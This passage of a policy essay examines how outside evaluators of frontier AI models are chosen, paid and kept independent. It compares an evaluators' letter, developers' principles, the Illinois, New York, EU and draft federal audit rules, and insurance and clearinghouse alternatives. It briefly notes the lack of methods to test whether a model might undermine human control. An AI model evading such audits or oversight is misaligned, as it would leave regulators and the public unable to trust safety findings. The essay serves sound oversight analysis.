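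The ownership rule applies to AI companies in general, so it would cover control by a competitor as well as by the developer being tested. It might not exclude Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested, because a small stake may not count as ownership. The rule on other business would exclude an evaluator that earns most of its money from consulting for the developer. Anthropic's joint investment with Accenture is harder to judge because its purpose is evaluation, but partners in a joint investment share more interests than a client and its inspector normally do.

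The letter comes closer than AEF-1 to addressing evaluators' fear of losing future work. It asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions or for choosing reasonable methods, and to protect them against retaliatory lawsuits. It also calls for funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident of being paid after a critical report. A three-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel would do this until it expired. But the developer could then decline to renew it without giving a reason, and it would be difficult to prove that the decision was retaliation.

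Two other demands in the letter would give readers more information. The first is that companies bring in several evaluators and encourage them to say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. The second is that companies redact only to protect critical interests, and do so within a time limit. OpenAI's published contract excerpts would not meet the second demand because they set no deadline for approval. But the letter counts intellectual property as a critical interest, so Anthropic could argue it was entitled to remove most of METR's best evidence in November.

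The signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators, signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't bind even their own organisations. An evaluator whose head signed it would look inconsistent if it then accepted worse terms, but it wouldn't be breaking a contract. The Forum accepts that its list is incomplete and wants people to turn such conditions into standards and enforce them.

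### What developers have agreed to

Developers describe outside testing more cautiously. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), a company's own teams first assess what a model can do and then assess its safeguards. Outside assessors "can complement and support" both stages. Where appropriate, they may help confirm the company's claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise.

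This is a sensible description of how a company might use experts, but it treats outside testing as an optional addition to the company's own, whereas the evaluators' letter treats it as a check on the company. The difference matters when a test would be inconvenient, because the developers' approach lets a company decide that its own staff have enough expertise and that an outside assessment isn't appropriate this time.

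OpenAI's rule against tying payment to results matches the letter, but its control over publications about unreleased models does not. Anthropic's criteria on equity and dependence are closer to the letter, though Anthropic decides who meets them.

The developers' own principles are therefore most specific about outright bribery, which few people think is the main problem, and least specific about the powers developers would most want to keep, such as choosing the evaluator and deciding whether to hire it again.

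### American state laws

California and New York both regulate large developers of frontier models, but neither requires an outside audit. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the text of New York's law on the State Senate website lists "using third parties" among the subjects it must cover. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the equivalent provisions in both laws as a commitment that the developer writes for itself rather than a requirement to have an audit. A developer might be able to comply by describing a very limited use of outside testers.

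New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), lawmakers quietly removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. Illinois kept its audit requirement, although it also faced strong opposition from technology companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI.

Illinois' governor signed that law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The law counts a developer as large if it had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

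The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. The payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The act's definitions don't explain what counts as a financial interest. Shares clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. Individual auditors' conflicts don't disqualify them, but the audit report must list everyone involved and any conflicts they have. This disclosure rule is broader than AEF-1's employment question and should cover an auditor who is discussing a job with the developer.

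The auditor also has a legal right to see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. METR never had this right at Anthropic. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the premises. These limits protect secrets, but they could also make a long technical review slow and prone to mistakes.

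However, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly means publishing a framework and following it. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for a model that scores at least 80 on a hacking test, when most experts would set the threshold at 50. A model that scores 75 gets no extra safeguards, and the auditor can truthfully report full compliance. Misleading people about the risk would break the law, but choosing a high threshold isn't necessarily misleading.

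The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards exist for checking whether a company has followed its own procedures. But if Cotra is right that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, then there are no such standards yet for that question, which is the most important one.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send it to two state offices. The developer may first redact trade secrets and details that would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Yet the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem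 to have expected the state to receive some. An explicit right of access would have let Illinois officials read the evidence in confidence, which is what Byrne wanted Anthropic to allow.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. The embarrassment of refusing an audit would probably hurt a well-known developer more than the penalty.

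Illinois has made outside review compulsory, but developers still hire their own auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The same arrangement encouraged false reports under Gujarat's old system. The act includes no plan to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (large-scale risk to society) to assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The code emphasises assessing a model before it reaches the market and continuing to monitor it afterwards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

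The code expects signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own staff. It allows exceptions, including when a model is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or when the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. It also calls for appropriate access, but people could easily disagree about how much access is appropriate.

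Europe's AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models, is working out which evaluators count as qualified and independent. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, who commented on how the office should score financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should be free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The office says its views may still change.

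An official score would be better than letting each developer decide whether its evaluator is independent. But the office chose the experts partly for their experience of evaluating such models, so some probably work for organisations that the office will later score. Those experts face the same conflict as the people who wrote AEF-1, although here a public body makes the decision.

The office also has to decide how to combine independence and skill in its assessment of evaluators. If it added the two scores, an excellent laboratory that earned 80% of its income from one developer might still pass. Requiring a minimum score on each would prevent that, but fewer evaluators would qualify, and more developers could use the exception for those that can't find a qualified evaluator. Even METR might fail a strict test of "operational influence", because it needs developers' cooperation. Europe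 may have to accept evaluators that aren't fully independent while it pays for more evaluators to develop.

### Measures in Washington

In the summer of 2026, Illinois' law was the only one in the United States to require a third-party AI audit. That June, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre for AI standards, CAISI, would license and oversee private "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that large developers would need an audit from one of them twice a year.

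The draft would go further than Illinois because the verifiers would examine the models with their own tools and methods. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares this with crash-testing a car instead of checking its maker's paperwork. The distinction is a good one, though Fathom is not neutral, since it is a non-profit that campaigns for such verifiers.

Proposals also differ on what should happen after a bad result. Under the draft, attorneys general could ask a court to stop a dangerous model. Fathom reports that Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter a model's release if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risk, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. Stronger consequences make an honest finding more useful to the public but also give a developer more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

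President Trump signed an executive order on the most powerful models the same week the draft appeared. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The government could then run its own tests, but the framework doesn't require developers to hire outside testers.

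### Who should choose the evaluator?

Reformers have proposed several alternatives to the present arrangement. They differ most in who would choose, pay and dismiss the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois' yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Audits with graded assurance | Developer, unless another rule assigns the auditor | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
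| Licensed private verifiers | Developer, from a list of licensed firms | Developer | Developer; the government can also withdraw the licence |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer, though the developer can change insurers |
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Contributors to the fund | The administrator |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Government, though a developer may be able to refuse access |

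Brundage and colleagues, who also proposed an "auditor of auditors", want to grade audits on four levels, from a time-limited review of a system to continuous checking designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. Grades would help readers distinguish an afternoon spent with a final checkpoint from six months inside the company. But they would measure thoroughness rather than independence, and a company could still buy a very thorough audit from a firm that badly needs its next contract. The proposal therefore has to be combined with rules on how auditors are hired.

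Licensing would let a government exclude incompetent or dishonest verifiers. *Bill spotlight* (Axios, 2025) describes an early version of the idea, a California bill backed by Fathom. Under the bill, a developer could volunteer for certification and receive some legal immunity if its product later caused harm. In June 2026, the bill's sponsor and a colleague with a related bill agreed to make their bills work together, according to *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (MLex, 2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders a study of whether licensing verifiers is feasible and what it would cost.

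Licensed verifiers would still compete for customers. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* presents the market as an advantage, and competition could produce better and cheaper tests. It could also produce easier ones, as it did among New York's licensed emissions garages. Immunity for developers would increase that risk because a pass would be worth much more to them. The licensing body would need to repeat some of the tests itself and withdraw licences from verifiers that miss obvious faults.

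The federal draft would also shield verifiers from liability. Some protection is justified because a small evaluator couldn't survive a lawsuit from a developer. But if the shield also stopped victims from suing a careless verifier, it would remove one of the few penalties for passing a dangerous model. Lawmakers could protect verifiers from lawsuits by the developers they criticise while still letting victims sue.

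Compulsory insurance would let the insurer choose the evaluator, and the insurer has a strong reason to want an accurate estimate because it loses money if the evaluator is too lenient. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The insurer should expect to pay an average of $10 million a year in claims. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at 0.1%, the insurer might charge little more than $1 million a year and lose about $9 million a year on average.

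The insurer may not discover its mistake for a long time, though. With a 1% yearly risk, there is a 90% chance of ten years without a claim, during which the careless insurer would look cheaper and more profitable than the careful one. Insurers also have too little reason to check for catastrophes, although they have good reason to check for ordinary accidents. An insurer with $5 billion of capital can lose no more than that, so it loses the same amount whether the damage is $5 billion or $500 billion.

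Insurance could also create new ties. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, previously advised Transluce. Dattani signed the Forum's letter as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might gain customers if the law made developers buy insurance. That is not improper, but evaluators would need to disclose ties to insurers as well as to developers.

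A pooled fund would deal more directly with the choice of evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or vendors they chose. This is nearly true for unreleased models, but METR and academics also test released ones without an invitation. Tech Policy Press has published another plan for funding assessors, modelled on TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began with steam boilers. The plan's supporters want to create trusted institutions before an AI disaster, rather than after one, as has often happened with other technologies.

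With one clearinghouse, evaluators would need to please the clearinghouse instead of developers. A good organisation with unusual methods might fail to get accreditation and have no other source of money. That risk is serious because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says, it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by reserving part of its money for methods that its own experts doubt. It would also need a law or contract giving its evaluators access, because developers that can't choose their evaluators might refuse them access.

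When a government institute tests a model, the developer pays no fee and cannot replace the tester. Governments can also hold classified information about weapons, and may be the only suitable testers for some biological and military risks. UK AISI and its counterparts in other countries have completed their first joint guidance for private evaluators, which should make results easier to compare.

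But governments have interests of their own. They want their AI industries to succeed, and their armies and ministries use the same models. They may also publish less than a private evaluator would. In November 2026, The Information reported that the Trump administration would not disclose information about its AI testing programme (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A public institute can be independent of developers and still publish little, so a law that gives it access to models should also require it to publish its conclusions.
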